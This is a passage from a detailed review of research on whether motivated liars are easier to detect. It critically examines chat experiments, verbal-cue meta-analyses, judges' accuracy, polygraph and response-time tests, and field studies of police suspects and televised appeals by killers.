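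Woodworth and colleagues' measure of error may also exaggerate the benefit of motivation. Senders with the incentive rated themselves as less truthful (5.30 against 5.92 across all four topics). If a partner gives every statement a 7, a lie that the sender rates as 1 produces a larger error than one rated as 3, even though the partner believes both equally. If the whole drop in self-ratings came from the lies, it would add about 0.6 points to the average error, which is more than half of the increase in chat. But the drop was similar in both settings, so it can't explain why the incentive had different effects in them.

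The experiment does not show whether motivated senders benefited from the missing nonverbal cues, the extra time or the chance to edit. Woodworth and colleagues suggest giving face-to-face speakers as much preparation time as people have in chat. They also suggest having readers judge transcripts of lies told face to face, which would remove the face and voice without giving liars extra time or the chance to edit. DePaulo's group found in 1983 that motivation helped liars when judges read transcripts of their speech, so editing may not be necessary.

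### The words the liars chose

*On Lying and Being Lied To* (Hancock, Curry and colleagues, 2008) analyses the language of the chat conversations from this experiment. *See No Evil* (Hancock, Woodworth and Goorha, 2010) is a journal article that reports the detection results. Both add detail to the 2005 findings, but they are not replications, because all three papers draw on the same students.

The 2008 paper reports that partners were 42.6% accurate with motivated liars and 55.6% accurate with unmotivated ones. Those percentages match 29 correct judgments out of 68 and 40 out of 72. Even if every judgment is treated as independent, the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, so accuracy is weaker evidence than the error scores. The counts also give an overall accuracy of about 49%, but the paper reports 53.5%.

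Hancock and colleagues analyzed the language with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that sorts words into categories and calculates how common each category is. Motivation appeared to affect two kinds of word: causal words, such as "because", and negations, such as "never".

| Words | Incentive | Share of words in lies | Share of words in truths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal words | Yes | 0.86% | 1.44% |
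| Negations | Yes | 1.88% | 2.06% |
| Negations | No | 2.61% | 1.90% |

The results for negations fit the hypothesis, because the difference between lies and truths was larger without an incentive, though still not quite significant (p = 0.07). The results for causal words do not fit it. Unmotivated liars used them about equally often in lies and truths, so the incentive seems to have created a cue.

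Hancock and colleagues suggest that motivated liars avoid giving reasons because each one is another claim that could trip them up. In a sample conversation, a motivated liar who had to describe a recent mistake claimed to have forgotten a shift at work, then immediately asked which class the partner had missed. When the partner asked about the job, the liar talked about shelving books in a library. The liar wrote a lot but never explained how they came to forget the shift.

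The difference in causal words is very small, about one fewer in a message of 156 words, which is roughly the average length of a lie. The statistical evidence is also thin. The test of whether the pattern depended on motivation and on who was writing gave F(1,31) = 4.03, right at the usual threshold for significance, and causal words were one of eleven language measures, any of which could have reached that threshold by chance.

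The partners' questions were a clearer sign of unmotivated lying. Their question scores averaged 17.1 when an unmotivated liar was lying and 8.8 when the same person was telling the truth. With motivated liars, the scores were almost equal, at 13.7 and 12.8. Hancock and colleagues describe these scores as counts, but they are more likely to be percentages of sentences, because partners wrote only about 19 sentences per lie.

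Partners may have asked more questions because they were suspicious, or because a careless lie left obvious gaps. Either way, motivated liars avoided prompting these extra questions. Their lies must have seemed more natural to the people reading them, even if they contained fewer causal words.

None of these patterns helped the partners judge the messages accurately. No language measure correlated significantly with their accuracy, and the largest correlation was 0.21. Yet an equation using six features of the liars' words classified 66.7% of the messages correctly, and another using only the partners' words did equally well. Like the equations that Hartwig and Bond collected, these would probably do worse on new messages.

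To find out whether motivation reduces the information such equations use, researchers would need to fit one equation to the motivated liars' messages and another to the unmotivated liars', then test both on new conversations. Hancock and colleagues had too little data to do this well, with only 33 pairs in the language analysis.

The experiment also can't test Burgoon and Floyd's prediction that motivation would improve the wording of truths as well, because the incentive applied only to the lies.

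### Counting words across many studies

Hauch's meta-analysis covers 44 datasets in which computers counted words in lies and truths. She predicted that the differences between the two would shrink as motivation rose, and grouped the studies into three levels: no incentive, a small or moderate incentive, and high motivation. Every study in the high-motivation group used real cases.

Of the cues Hauch tested, these seven differed significantly between the levels. She gives a positive sign to cues that are more common in truths, but in this table a positive d again means that the cue is more common in lies.

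| Cue | Example | No incentive | Small or moderate incentive | Real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | "I was at home" has four | −0.47 | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| Time words | "We left an hour later" | −0.20 | 0.02 | −0.09 |
| Variety of words | "It was fine and the food was fine" has little | 0.17 | 0.12 | −0.67 |
| Sentence length | "I left. It was late." has short sentences | −0.09 | −0.15 | 0.21 |
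| Negative emotion words | "I hated that worthless job" | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Emotion words of any kind | "I was happy, then bitter" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Sensory words | "I could hear the rain" | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.21 |

Hauch concluded that only the results for number of words and time words supported her prediction. The change in the number of words is large enough to matter. A perfectly informed judge using length alone would classify 59% of statements correctly when there was no incentive, but only 54% when there was a small or moderate one.

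Her conclusion depends heavily on the real cases. If we compare only the first two levels, six of the seven differences shrink when senders have an incentive, and the median absolute d falls from 0.20 to 0.12. In the real cases, the median rises to 0.21. This would fit Burgoon's 2015 account, in which a modest incentive helps people control their words but a frightening situation overwhelms them.

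But the same pattern could easily arise even if motivation had no effect. Hauch reported only the cues that differed significantly between levels, which favours cues with an extreme average at one level, most likely a level with few studies. These cues' averages come from 4 to 11 studies without an incentive, 6 to 22 with a small or moderate one, and 2 to 4 with high motivation. The middle level would therefore tend to show the smallest differences.

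The studies also differ in who lied and about what. All four studies of children are in the group without an incentive, where they make up more than a third of the studies that counted words. Children may be worse at inventing a long story. Most of the real cases concerned unpleasant events, and Hauch found that negative emotion words were a better cue in accounts of such events (d = 0.39) than in neutral ones (d = 0.16). The value of 0.56 in real cases may therefore reflect the subject of the lies as well as the liars' motivation.

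Hauch also warns that in real cases, the way a suspect spoke may have influenced the outcome that researchers use to judge who was lying. If investigators pursue people whose statements sound angry or evasive, those features will look like better cues to lying than they are.

The chat experiment could have provided a cleaner comparison because it varied only the incentive. But Hauch did not assign it a level of motivation, so these figures exclude it. A separate comparison of settings did include it, and found that lies were longer than truths in typed conversations (d = 0.41) and shorter in interviews (d = −0.35). A detector that treats brevity as a sign of lying would therefore make systematic mistakes on chat messages, whatever the senders' motivation.

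### Cues in the story itself

Word counts miss much of what makes a story believable. Forensic psychologists in Germany and several other countries assess testimony with Criteria-Based Content Analysis, a checklist of 19 features that should be more common in accounts of real experience. These include spontaneous corrections ("It was Tuesday, no, Wednesday") and admitted gaps in memory ("I don't remember what he was wearing").

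The reasoning behind these two criteria is that liars want to seem credible, so they avoid corrections and admissions that they think will make them look unreliable. Truth tellers are less guarded and include them. In the 2003 inventory, liars admitted gaps in memory less often than truth tellers did (d = −0.42, from five estimates). If liars leave these things out because they want to be believed, stronger motivation could make the cue larger, contrary to the hypothesis. A trained reader may become suspicious of a statement with no doubts or corrections, even if it satisfies an untrained reader.

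Vrij and colleagues looked for cues that an interviewer could notice during a conversation, since nobody can count every detail while listening. These cues include complications, which make the story less simple; common knowledge details, which anyone could give about that kind of event; and self-handicapping strategies, which are excuses for not giving information.

| Cue | Example | d |
|---|---|---|
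| Total details | "We took the red tram to the harbour at noon" | −0.28 to −0.45 |
| Complications | "The museum was shut, so we had to go back on Friday" | −0.51 to −0.62 |
| Common knowledge details | "We walked round the museum and looked at the paintings" | 0.40 to 0.46 |
| Self-handicapping strategies | "I can't say much about the flight because I slept through it" | 0.37 to 0.50 |

The ranges cover people's first accounts, the new information they added in a second account, and the two combined. A perfectly informed judge could classify 60% to 62% of statements correctly from complications alone. A liar's attempt at control can also become a cue, as in self-handicapping. Liars would like to say less, but they worry that "I don't remember" sounds suspicious, so they add a reason.

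This meta-analysis by Vrij and colleagues did not test whether motivation affects these cues. They had planned to compare participants who received an incentive with participants who did not, but all 14 studies had offered one, such as money or course credit. The abstract is therefore misleading when it lists motivation among four moderators that "did not affect the results".

All the participants had something to gain, and the differences between lies and truths were still several times the 2003 median of 0.10, so incentives of this size don't eliminate verbal cues. The hypothesis could still be right if the differences would have been larger without an incentive.

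All the participants gave their accounts aloud, so Vrij and colleagues could not test whether writing would have helped the liars. A liar who knew about complications could reread a written account, notice that it was suspiciously smooth, and add a complication such as a cancelled train.

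## Whether stronger motivation makes lies easier to catch overall

An incentive seems to strengthen some cues, weaken others and reverse a few, so we can't tell from single cues whether motivated liars are easier to catch overall. The answer may also depend on how the lie is detected. A person listening to a stranger, an equation that weighs ten behaviours and an electrode on a fingertip use different evidence, and liars can control some of it better than the rest.

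### Human judges

Bond and DePaulo tested the effect of motivation both within and between studies. For the within-study test, they took 42 separate effects on judges' accuracy from 20 experiments that had varied the senders' motivation. On average, judges distinguished lies from truths better when the senders were motivated (d = 0.171, 95% CI 0.12 to 0.22). Bond and DePaulo counted this as support for the motivational impairment hypothesis.

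To see what a d of 0.171 means for accuracy, we have to remember that it is scaled by differences among judges. Judges' scores differ a good deal through luck alone, because each person judges so few statements. In the typical study a judge saw 16. If the judge has a 54% chance of being right about each one, the standard deviation of the score is

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 16) = 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points

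Multiplying by 0.171 gives an improvement of about 2.1 points. The improvement can also be estimated from judges' overall d of about 0.40, which corresponds to an accuracy four points above guessing. At that rate, 0.171 should add about 1.7 points. Motivation would then raise a judge's accuracy from roughly 53% to 55%.

The between-study test used many more judges and found almost no difference in accuracy. Accuracy averaged 53.36% in the 177 samples of judges who saw unmotivated senders and 53.85% in the 125 samples who saw motivated ones, a nonsignificant difference. When Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other features of the studies, the small difference reversed, with averages of 53.43% and 53.27%. They also calculated d for all the studies, including those in which judges rated honesty on a scale. By that measure, judges did slightly better with unmotivated senders (0.462 against 0.397),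 but this difference also became nonsignificant after adjustment.

Motivation could have had only a limited effect on how accurately judges detected lies. Average accuracy in a sample of judges ranged from 31% to 73%, but much of that range comes from small samples. Bond and DePaulo estimated that the true averages vary across studies with a standard deviation of only 4.5 percentage points. Even in a study one standard deviation above the mean, judges would be right about 58% of the time.

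### Why the two comparisons disagree

The two results differ on whether motivation has any effect, but both are consistent with an effect too small for an interviewer to notice. The published test statistic for the difference between 53.36% and 53.85% implies a standard error of about 0.49 points, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 1.4. The experiments suggest a gain of about two points.

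The experiments control for more and would normally deserve more trust, but the margin of error around 0.171 is probably too narrow. Several of the 42 effects come from the same experiments. Bond and DePaulo also based their margins of error on the number of judges rather than the number of senders, and the typical study had only 16 senders. If the motivated half happened to include two very bad liars, every judge would find their lies easy to catch, and adding more judges would not correct the error.

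To see roughly how much this matters, suppose the true effect of motivation varies between experiments with a standard deviation of 0.37, as judges' accuracy did between studies that used rating scales. Twenty experiments would then give a standard error of at least 0.37/√20, or 0.083. The estimate of 0.171 would be only about two standard errors from zero, so the effect would still probably be positive, but the evidence would be much weaker than the published interval suggests.

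Some of the experiments may also have put pressure on people only when they lied, as the incentive in Woodworth and colleagues' chat experiment did. Judges would then have become more accurate because the pressure itself distinguished lies from truths. That difference disappears in police interrogations, which the between-study comparison includes, because an innocent suspect has as much to fear as a guilty one.

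But the between-study comparison could also hide a real effect. Bond and DePaulo adjusted for whether the experimenter gave senders time to prepare, but could not adjust for how hard people rehearsed. In experiments that varied preparation, judges were slightly less accurate with planned statements (d = −0.144), an effect nearly as large as that of motivation and in the opposite direction. A suspect who cares enough to rehearse at length could gain about as much from rehearsing as he loses through nerves.

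On balance, laboratory incentives probably make liars slightly easier for people to catch. Comparisons between studies make it seem unlikely that this advantage becomes large when the stakes are high.

### People who look guilty because they want to be believed

Motivation had a clearer effect on how honest people seemed. Judges called 57.24% of statements truthful when senders had no special motivation and 53.43% when they did. On silent video, the figures were 54.44% and 46.84%. Motivation had no significant effect when judges only heard the senders.

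These figures cover lies and truths together. With equal numbers of each, we can work out what happened to them separately:

truths believed = accuracy + truth judgments − 50

lies caught = accuracy − truth judgments + 50

| Senders | Truths believed | Lies caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special motivation | 60.6% | 46.1% | 53.4% |
| Motivated | 57.3% | 50.4% | 53.9% |

The results are approximate, because more studies reported accuracy than reported the share of truth judgments. They show how easily researchers could mistake general suspicion for skill. An experimenter who scored only the lies would find that judges caught four more per hundred when senders were motivated, but would miss that the same judges also disbelieved three more honest people per hundred.

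Judges of silent video were right 50.5% of the time on average. If that figure applied to motivated and unmotivated senders alike, judges would believe about 46% of motivated senders' lies and about 47% of their truths, so they would disbelieve motivated honest senders more often than they believed them.

Bond and DePaulo explain the pattern with what they call a double standard. People see their own lies as practical and mostly harmless, and feel little guilt or anxiety about them. They judge other people's lies much more harshly. When college students rated 555 personality traits, they rated being a liar lowest. People therefore imagine that a liar must be in torment, and expect to see fidgeting, averted eyes and difficulty speaking.

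Most liars don't feel tormented, so they don't match the stereotype and judges believe them. Someone who fears being disbelieved may match it closely, whether or not the fear comes from lying. Bond and DePaulo add that high stakes rarely make liars feel guiltier, because a person with a lot to lose can easily find an excuse for lying. On this account, motivation makes liars and truth tellers look equally dishonest, so judges' accuracy doesn't change.

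The difference between sight and sound fits this account because the stereotype is largely visual. The difference fits the motivational impairment hypothesis less well, because motivated liars' higher pitch was the largest change in the 2003 cue inventory, yet wanting to be believed did not make senders sound less truthful. Judges may not have noticed the higher pitch, or may not have known what it meant.

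Judges also seem to learn little from what they see. In Bond and DePaulo's analysis of silent videos, mean accuracy (d) was 0.01 when judges saw only the face, −0.15 when they saw only the body and 0.12 when they saw both. If motivated liars do reveal their lies through their faces and bodies, untrained viewers make little use of those cues.

The difference could come from the judges rather than the senders. A police officer watching a murder suspect may well be more suspicious than a student watching another student. Bond and DePaulo did find that professional lie catchers called fewer statements truthful than other people did (52.28% against 55.69%), but they adjusted for the judges' expertise. They also note that researchers usually don't tell judges what the senders stand to gain or lose.

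After adjustment for other features of the studies, judges called 57.19% of unmotivated senders' statements truthful, compared with 55.66% of motivated senders' statements. The adjustment reduced the gap from 3.8 percentage points to 1.5, so more than half of the original gap may have come from differences in medium, preparation and other features.

Bond and DePaulo used the double standard to interpret results they already had. They did not set out to test it, and thought it too obvious to need a test. It also conflicts with their own experimental finding that judges gained two points, which would not have happened if motivation affected liars and truth tellers equally. A proper test would measure how anxious each sender looked, then check whether that explained the loss of credibility among both liars and truth tellers.

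### Equations that combine cues

People may fail to catch more motivated liars because they look for the wrong thing, even if the evidence is there. Hartwig and Bond avoided this problem by studying equations that researchers had fitted to statements already known to be lies or truths. For each of 144 samples of senders, they recorded R, the correlation between the equation's predictions and whether the statements were actually true.

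| Senders' motivation | Samples | R | Accuracy on the statements used for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 0.54 | 74% |
| Moderate | 41 | 0.48 | 71% |
| High | 16 | 0.55 | 74% |

The last column converts R to accuracy with the same bell-curve assumptions as before. The three values of R did not differ significantly, and differences this large would turn up by chance about a third of the time. Hartwig and Bond also compared the highly motivated samples with all the others. Motivation made no significant difference, either before or after they adjusted for emotion, student status, the setting, the medium and the content of the lie.

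The value is lowest for moderate motivation, but the dip is well within the range of chance. Also, the moderately motivated senders were mostly in laboratories, while the highly motivated ones were all in natural settings. The dip would fit Ekman's suggestion that mild fear makes a liar more alert and strong fear ruins the lie, but it is at best a reason to investigate further.

Hartwig and Bond estimate that the equations would be less accurate on new statements, at about 68%. They made that correction for the whole collection, not for each level of motivation, so the three values in the table may be inflated by different amounts.

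The 68% is also affected by one unusual sample, in which a researcher used 255 features of speech to classify 8,406 utterances from only 32 speakers. This sample raises the average numbers of statements and cues used in the correction. Without it, the same calculation gives about 66%.

The equations were also not significantly better at detecting lies that came with strong emotion (R = 0.55) than other lies (R = 0.51). These results don't support the prediction by critics such as Buckley that lies would become easier to detect as conditions came closer to real life. Hartwig and Bond concluded that practitioners have no good reason to dismiss laboratory research as artificial.

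### How much the flat result can rule out

The estimate for highly motivated senders is imprecise because it rests on only 16 samples. Pooling the 16 values in the appendix by Hartwig and Bond's method gives an R of about 0.53, close to the published 0.55, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.63. That interval corresponds to detection accuracy of 67% to 79%, compared with 74% for unmotivated senders. High motivation could therefore raise accuracy by about five percentage points or lower it by about seven, and either would be consistent with these data.

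R varies even more across the 16 individual samples, from 0.32 to 0.93. The highest value comes from just six statements, which an equation with two or three cues can fit almost perfectly by chance.

Hartwig and Bond emphasise that detectability is stable, calculating that it varied less, relative to its average, than the results in 300 of 355 other areas of social psychology. That comparison slightly overstates the stability. R can't fall below zero, and fitting an equation to its own data raises R even when the cues are useless, so the average is high and the relative variation looks small. They estimate that the true R lies between about 0.38 and 0.64 in two-thirds of samples. Some lies are therefore much easier to detect than others, but motivation doesn't seem to be the main reason.

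A larger difficulty is that the hypothesis makes opposite predictions for words and nonverbal behaviour, but most of these equations could use any cues the researchers had measured. On average, about 62% of the cues came from what people said or wrote, 20% were visible and 11% were vocal. The rest were general impressions, such as nervousness. One of the highly motivated samples consisted of company financial statements, which provide no facial or vocal cues.

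Suppose that an equation uses nonverbal cues with a combined d of 0.6 and verbal cues with a combined d of 0.9. If the two sets are independent, the total is √(0.6² + 0.9²), or 1.08. If motivation has the effects the hypothesis predicts, raising the nonverbal figure to 0.9 and lowering the verbal one to 0.6, the total is still 1.08. A flat overall R is therefore evidence against the popular idea that high stakes make lies easy to spot, but much weaker evidence against the original hypothesis. To test that hypothesis, reviewers would have to compare motivation levels separately for equations that use only words and equations that use only face, body or voice.

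The result also doesn't show whether the same cues work at each level of motivation, because researchers fitted a new equation to every sample. In the earlier calculation with seven cues, weights fitted to unmotivated lies failed on motivated ones, while refitted weights did well. Hartwig and Bond's method would count both sets of weights as successes and miss the first set's failure on motivated lies. They mention Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke's suggestion that high-stakes lies may come with different cues rather than stronger ones, but say the question was outside the scope of their review.

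### When the situation affects everyone

Hartwig and Bond suggest that context overshadowing, an idea they take from Aldert Vrij, explains why detectability stays the same as motivation increases. A tense situation affects liars and honest people alike, and its effect on behaviour can be much larger than the effect of lying. They contrast this with the leakage hypothesis, which focuses on the liar's feelings and tends to leave out the fear that honest suspects also feel.

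Context overshadowing overlaps with the double standard, but it concerns how people behave under pressure, so it applies to an equation based on gesture counts as well as to a human observer. The double standard adds a reason why observers interpret that behaviour as dishonest.

Pressure can make lies harder to detect because people react to it differently. If it made everyone fidget more by the same amount, d would stay the same. Suppose liars fidget 0.4 times a minute more than truth tellers and the standard deviation is 2, which gives a d of 0.20. If some suspects freeze under pressure and others can't sit still, the standard deviation might rise to 3. The same gap of 0.4 would then give a d of only 0.13.

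If overshadowing is taken literally, then, lies should become harder to detect as the pressure rises. Hartwig and Bond found no sign of this either. Perhaps people do react in much the same way, or perhaps extra leakage by liars roughly offsets the extra noise. It is impossible to tell which from their data, because R combines the size of the gap and the spread into one number. Researchers would need the averages and standard deviations for liars and truth tellers at each level of pressure.

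### Skin conductance and the polygraph

The results are different for instruments, at least when they measure sweat. In *The validity of psychophysiological detection of information with the Guilty Knowledge Test*, Ben-Shakhar and Elaad combined 80 laboratory studies of skin conductance, which is how easily a small current passes through slightly sweaty skin, and found that the test worked better in studies that had motivated participants to beat it.

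The Guilty Knowledge Test, now more often called the Concealed Information Test, looks for recognition of details of a crime rather than for lying itself. An examiner asks a multiple-choice question about the crime, such as what the thief took, and includes the correct answer among several plausible wrong ones. Someone who recognises the correct answer tends to respond to it more strongly than to the others, as people do when they hear their own name. An innocent person who doesn't know which answer is correct has no reason to single it out.

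This design keeps fear from being mistaken for guilt, which interviewers cannot do. An innocent suspect may be terrified, but the fear affects responses to all the answers alike. With five questions and five answers to each, an innocent person has a 1 in 5⁵, or 1 in 3,125, chance of responding most strongly to the correct answer every time. If motivation makes the correct answer more important to a guilty person, it strengthens that person's response without making innocent people look guiltier.

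The average effect size was 1.55, and it was 2.09 in studies that used a mock crime. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions about guilty and innocent people's scores, those figures would correspond to accuracies of about 78% and 85%. In ten studies that came closest to the best conditions for using the test, the effect size was 3.12, which would correspond to an accuracy of about 94%. All of these studies were done in laboratories, where the experimenter can make sure that guilty participants noticed the relevant details and innocent ones never heard of them.

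Motivation isn't necessary for the test to work. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad cite experiments that detected people's knowledge without motivating them or even asking them to answer aloud. The psychologist David Lykken, who devised the test, thought it would work equally well whether the suspect was frightened or calm. The meta-analysis suggests he was right that the test can work in either case, but that motivation affects the size of the response.

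The evidence that motivation itself causes better detection is weaker. Experiments that varied motivation directly gave conflicting results, and Ben-Shakhar and Elaad list about as many that failed to find an effect as found one. Their meta-analysis mostly compares different studies, and they found that asking at least five questions and having participants answer "no" were also associated with better detection. If researchers who motivated their participants also tended to design better tests, some of the improvement attributed to motivation would be due to the design.

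The comparison question test, the polygraph test that American examiners use most often, compares responses to direct questions about the crime ("Did you break into the apartment?") with responses to questions about vague past misconduct ("Have you ever taken something that did not belong to you?"). Honts, Thurber and Handler, in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, combined 138 datasets and found that the test's performance improved linearly with motivation.

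That finding agrees with the skin conductance results, but the test can't rely on innocent people's ignorance. Anyone can tell which question concerns the burglary, and an innocent suspect may well find it the most frightening one. Supporters of the test think innocent people will worry more about the vague questions, but critics such as Ben-Shakhar doubt it. Higher stakes could improve the test only if they increased the difference between what worries guilty people and what worries innocent people.

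The relationship also comes from comparing datasets, so any other feature that tends to accompany high motivation could explain it. For example, the most motivated people may be real suspects, whom researchers may count as guilty only after a confession. Examiners often press for a confession after a failed test, so a guilty person who passes may never confess and may therefore be left out of the study. The test would then look more accurate among highly motivated people even if motivation had no effect. Mark Handler is affiliated with Converus, a company that sells lie detection, so he has a commercial interest in the result, although this is not evidence of an error.

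### Response times

Motivation seems to help liars when response times are used to detect lies. In *Lying takes time*, Kristina Suchotzki and colleagues sorted 114 computer-based studies by whether participants were told to avoid detection or given an incentive to do so.

| Motivation | Studies | d | Share of people slower when lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None reported | 85 | 1.33 | 91% |
| Instructions to lie convincingly or beat the test | 23 | 1.00 | 84% |
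| An incentive as well as instructions | 6 | 1.13 | 87% |

The values of d are not corrected for publication bias. They are also on a different scale from the d of a cue in an interview. Each person both lied and told the truth, and the researchers divided the average difference in response time by how much that difference varied from person to person. This removes the large variation between fast and slow people, so d comes out higher. The last column gives the share of people expected to answer more slowly when lying if the differences follow a bell curve.

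In most of these studies, the two response times correlated at about 0.88. Given that correlation, the overall d of 1.05, which is corrected for publication bias, would be about 0.51 on the scale used for interview cues. That is still strong compared with other cues in the literature, but no longer far stronger than all of them. Response times are most useful to an examiner who can compare a person's suspicious answers with the same person's truthful ones.

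The difference between studies with motivating instructions and studies without them was statistically significant, but part of it has nothing to do with motivation. The autobiographical Implicit Association Test had the smallest effect of the four procedures in the meta-analysis (d = 0.82), and all nine studies that used it gave motivating instructions. If we remove those nine studies and give every study equal weight, the average for studies with instructions rises from 1.00 to about 1.12, which closes more than a third of the gap.

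Suchotzki and her colleagues also analyzed response-time concealed information tests separately, so that the procedure varied less between studies. The effect size was d = 1.11 in studies with motivating instructions and d = 1.39 in studies without them, but the difference was not significant. The few studies with an incentive fell in between. The best guess is that instructions to beat the test weaken the cue somewhat, though nobody has shown this convincingly, and there is no sign that they strengthen it.

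The contrast with skin conductance makes sense if motivation's effect on a signal depends on how well people can control it. Few people can stop their palms from sweating when they recognise a murder weapon, but people can concentrate harder on giving a false answer quickly, or wait a little before giving a true one. DePaulo's group originally separated words from nonverbal cues because they thought words were easier to control, and the same may be true of response time. This explanation is plausible, but it draws on separate literatures rather than an experiment that motivated the same people and took both measurements.

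Such an experiment could also show whether motivated liars speed up their lies or slow down their truthful answers. Both strategies reduce the gap in response times, but an examiner could detect the second by looking for unusually slow truthful answers.

People who know what to do can almost eliminate the difference in response time between lies and truthful answers. Suchotzki and her colleagues separately combined 17 studies in which participants learned how the test worked or how to beat it. The average d was 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero, compared with 0.82 in uncoached groups from the same line of research. Some of the coached participants had learned to delay their truthful answers, and others had learned tricks aimed at different measurements, such as pressing their toes against the floor. Coaching reduced the response-time difference more than motivation did,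 which reduced it by perhaps a quarter.

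## Lies told when freedom or reputation is at stake

Researchers study serious lies using recordings of people whose freedom or reputation was already at stake. Most recordings come from police interviews, or from televised appeals by people who had killed the relative they were asking the public to find. If the motivational impairment hypothesis is right, these liars' manner should give them away more clearly than a student's would.

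### Suspects in police interviews

In 2002 Samantha Mann, Aldert Vrij and Ray Bull compared the true and false parts of interviews with 16 people suspected of crimes ranging from theft to murder. *The truth about lies* (Porter and ten Brinke, 2010) reports that the suspects paused for longer and blinked less when they were lying. An earlier case study of a murderer also found longer pauses, along with slower speech and more speech disturbances.

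We would expect someone who is thinking hard to pause more and blink less. *Detecting deception via eyeblink frequency modulation* describes many studies in which people blinked less as a task became more demanding, and treats the police suspects as an example of the same effect. The result therefore supports the idea that serious lies take effort, but gives little evidence about whether liars show fear. The result could also depend on timing, because some liars blink rapidly just after the lie. A coder who counted the next few seconds as part of the lie might find no drop in blinking.

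Comparing a person's lies with the same person's truths has the usual weakness that the two may concern different subjects, as when a suspect tells the truth about his breakfast but lies about the knife. The sample was also small, at 16 people. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an average change only if the change is at least about 0.7 times as large as the spread of such changes from person to person.

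In *Behavioral Cues to Deception vs. Topic Incriminating Potential in Criminal Confessions* (2005), Davis, Markus and colleagues tried to separate the effects of lying from those of discussing an incriminating topic. They took 337 short utterances from 28 videotaped confessions, checked the truth of each against the criminal investigation, and rated how incriminating its topic was on a four-point scale. The cues that distinguished false utterances from true ones included repeated words and phrases, bursts of disfluent speech and overdone nonverbal behaviour.

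Of the measures in the field studies, this rating comes closest to tracking how stakes vary within one interview. It could show whether a cue gets stronger as the topic becomes more dangerous, which a simple comparison of lies and truths can't. But each suspect contributed about 12 utterances, and one person's utterances resemble each other. If they correlated at only 0.2, the 337 utterances would carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. Everyone in the sample had also confessed, so suspects who lied successfully to the end are missing.

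### Killers who appealed for help

*Cry Me a River* (ten Brinke & Porter, 2012) is the largest of the field studies of behaviour. Ten Brinke and Porter collected news footage of 78 people pleading for a missing relative or for information about a murder. Courts later convicted 35 of them of involvement in the death. Coders who didn't know who was guilty classified the expression on the upper and lower face in each of 74,731 video frames, and a computer counted the words.

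The differences were clearest in the direct appeal, where the speaker asks the kidnapper to release the victim, the victim to make contact or the public to help. Fifty-two people made one, and half of them were lying. A smirk or other sign of happiness appeared on the lower face of 50% of the liars and 23% of the honest pleaders. Raised eyebrows, coded as surprise, appeared in 58% of the liars and 19% of the honest pleaders. Ten Brinke and Porter interpret the raised eyebrows as failed attempts to look sad, since anyone can raise their whole eyebrows but few people can deliberately raise only the inner ends, as happens in grief.

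These results partly support the leakage account. Some liars showed feelings that they would surely have preferred to hide. But fear, the emotion that is supposed to grow with the stakes, appeared on the lower face of six liars and six honest pleaders. It was rare on the upper face in both groups. Micro expressions were also rare and occurred about equally often in honest and deceptive appeals. The killers seem to have differed from the honest pleaders in how they felt about the victim, and a killer might feel the same way with no risk of getting caught.

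Wright Whelan, Wagstaff and Wheatcroft (2014), in *High Stakes Lies*, studied 32 appeals, half of them deceptive. Liars used more equivocal language ("kind of", "possibly"), looked away more and shook their heads more. Honest people more often expressed hope of finding the relative alive, spoke of the relative with affection, and referred to normal feelings or behaviour, as in "how could anybody do this". The two studies measured four behaviours in similar ways:

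| Behaviour | d in ten Brinke and Porter (direct appeals) | d in Wright Whelan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tentative or equivocal words | 1.09 | 0.77 |
| Looking away | 0.45, not significant | 1.32 |
| Number of words | −0.85 | About 0 |
| "Um" and "er" | −0.11 | 0.22 |

The values in the middle column were calculated from the published averages and test statistics. Only uncertain language was clearly more common among liars in both studies. The figure of 1.32 for looking away is based on 12 liars and seven honest people, because the researchers had to exclude anyone whose eyes were hidden or who was reading aloud. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 2.3, so the two results for gaze don't really conflict.

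Blinking looks less consistent. Liars blinked about 42 times a minute during their direct appeals and honest pleaders about 30 times, although the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). The liars' rate was only 40% higher, though Ten Brinke and Porter describe it as "nearly twice as quickly". Mann and her colleagues found the opposite in police suspects, who blinked less when they lied. Hiding an emotion may increase blinking, and inventing answers may reduce it. If so, the stakes alone couldn't predict whether liars blink more or less, because that would depend on the task.

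Neither study measured pitch, the cue that changed most with motivation in the 2003 inventory. However, Wright Whelan and colleagues describe an unpublished 2009 dissertation in which observers thought that people making false appeals had higher voices, spoke more hesitantly and looked away more. The dissertation also examined false confessions, but none of the cues it investigated appeared in them. Both kinds of lie could send someone to prison, so the difference is evidence against any theory in which the stakes alone determine how much a liar reveals.

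### How much the classification rates mean

Ten Brinke and Porter correctly classified 47 of the 52 direct appeals (90%) by combining surprise, happiness, tentative words and word count. They chose these four cues, from about 17 that were common enough to test, because they differed between the liars and truth-tellers among these same 52 people. Choosing cues this way inflates the accuracy. Even if all 17 were independent and unrelated to lying, the best four would typically classify about two-thirds of the appeals correctly. The actual result is well above that, so some of the differences are probably real.

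Wright Whelan and colleagues correctly classified 25 of their 32 appeals (78%), again using cues chosen from those same appeals. They acknowledge this and say the analysis was meant to show how useful the cues might be if they prove reliable.

The cases also differed in ways unrelated to lying. In the 2012 sample, 20 of the 35 killers were appealing about a spouse or partner, compared with one of the 43 honest pleaders. Someone who called every spouse or partner a liar and everyone else honest, without watching any videos, would be right about 62 of the 78 people, or 79%, and about 77% of those who made direct appeals. Parents of missing children made up most of the honest group, and a parent may well look and speak differently from a husband or wife even when both are innocent.

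The 2014 study has a similar problem with prepared statements. Eight of the 16 honest people were reading one, compared with only one of the 16 liars. Wright Whelan and colleagues excluded these people from the analysis of gaze but not from the analysis of words. Someone reading a statement is unlikely to say "kind of" or leave a sentence unfinished, so some of the liars' extra equivocation and speech errors may be ordinary features of unscripted speech.

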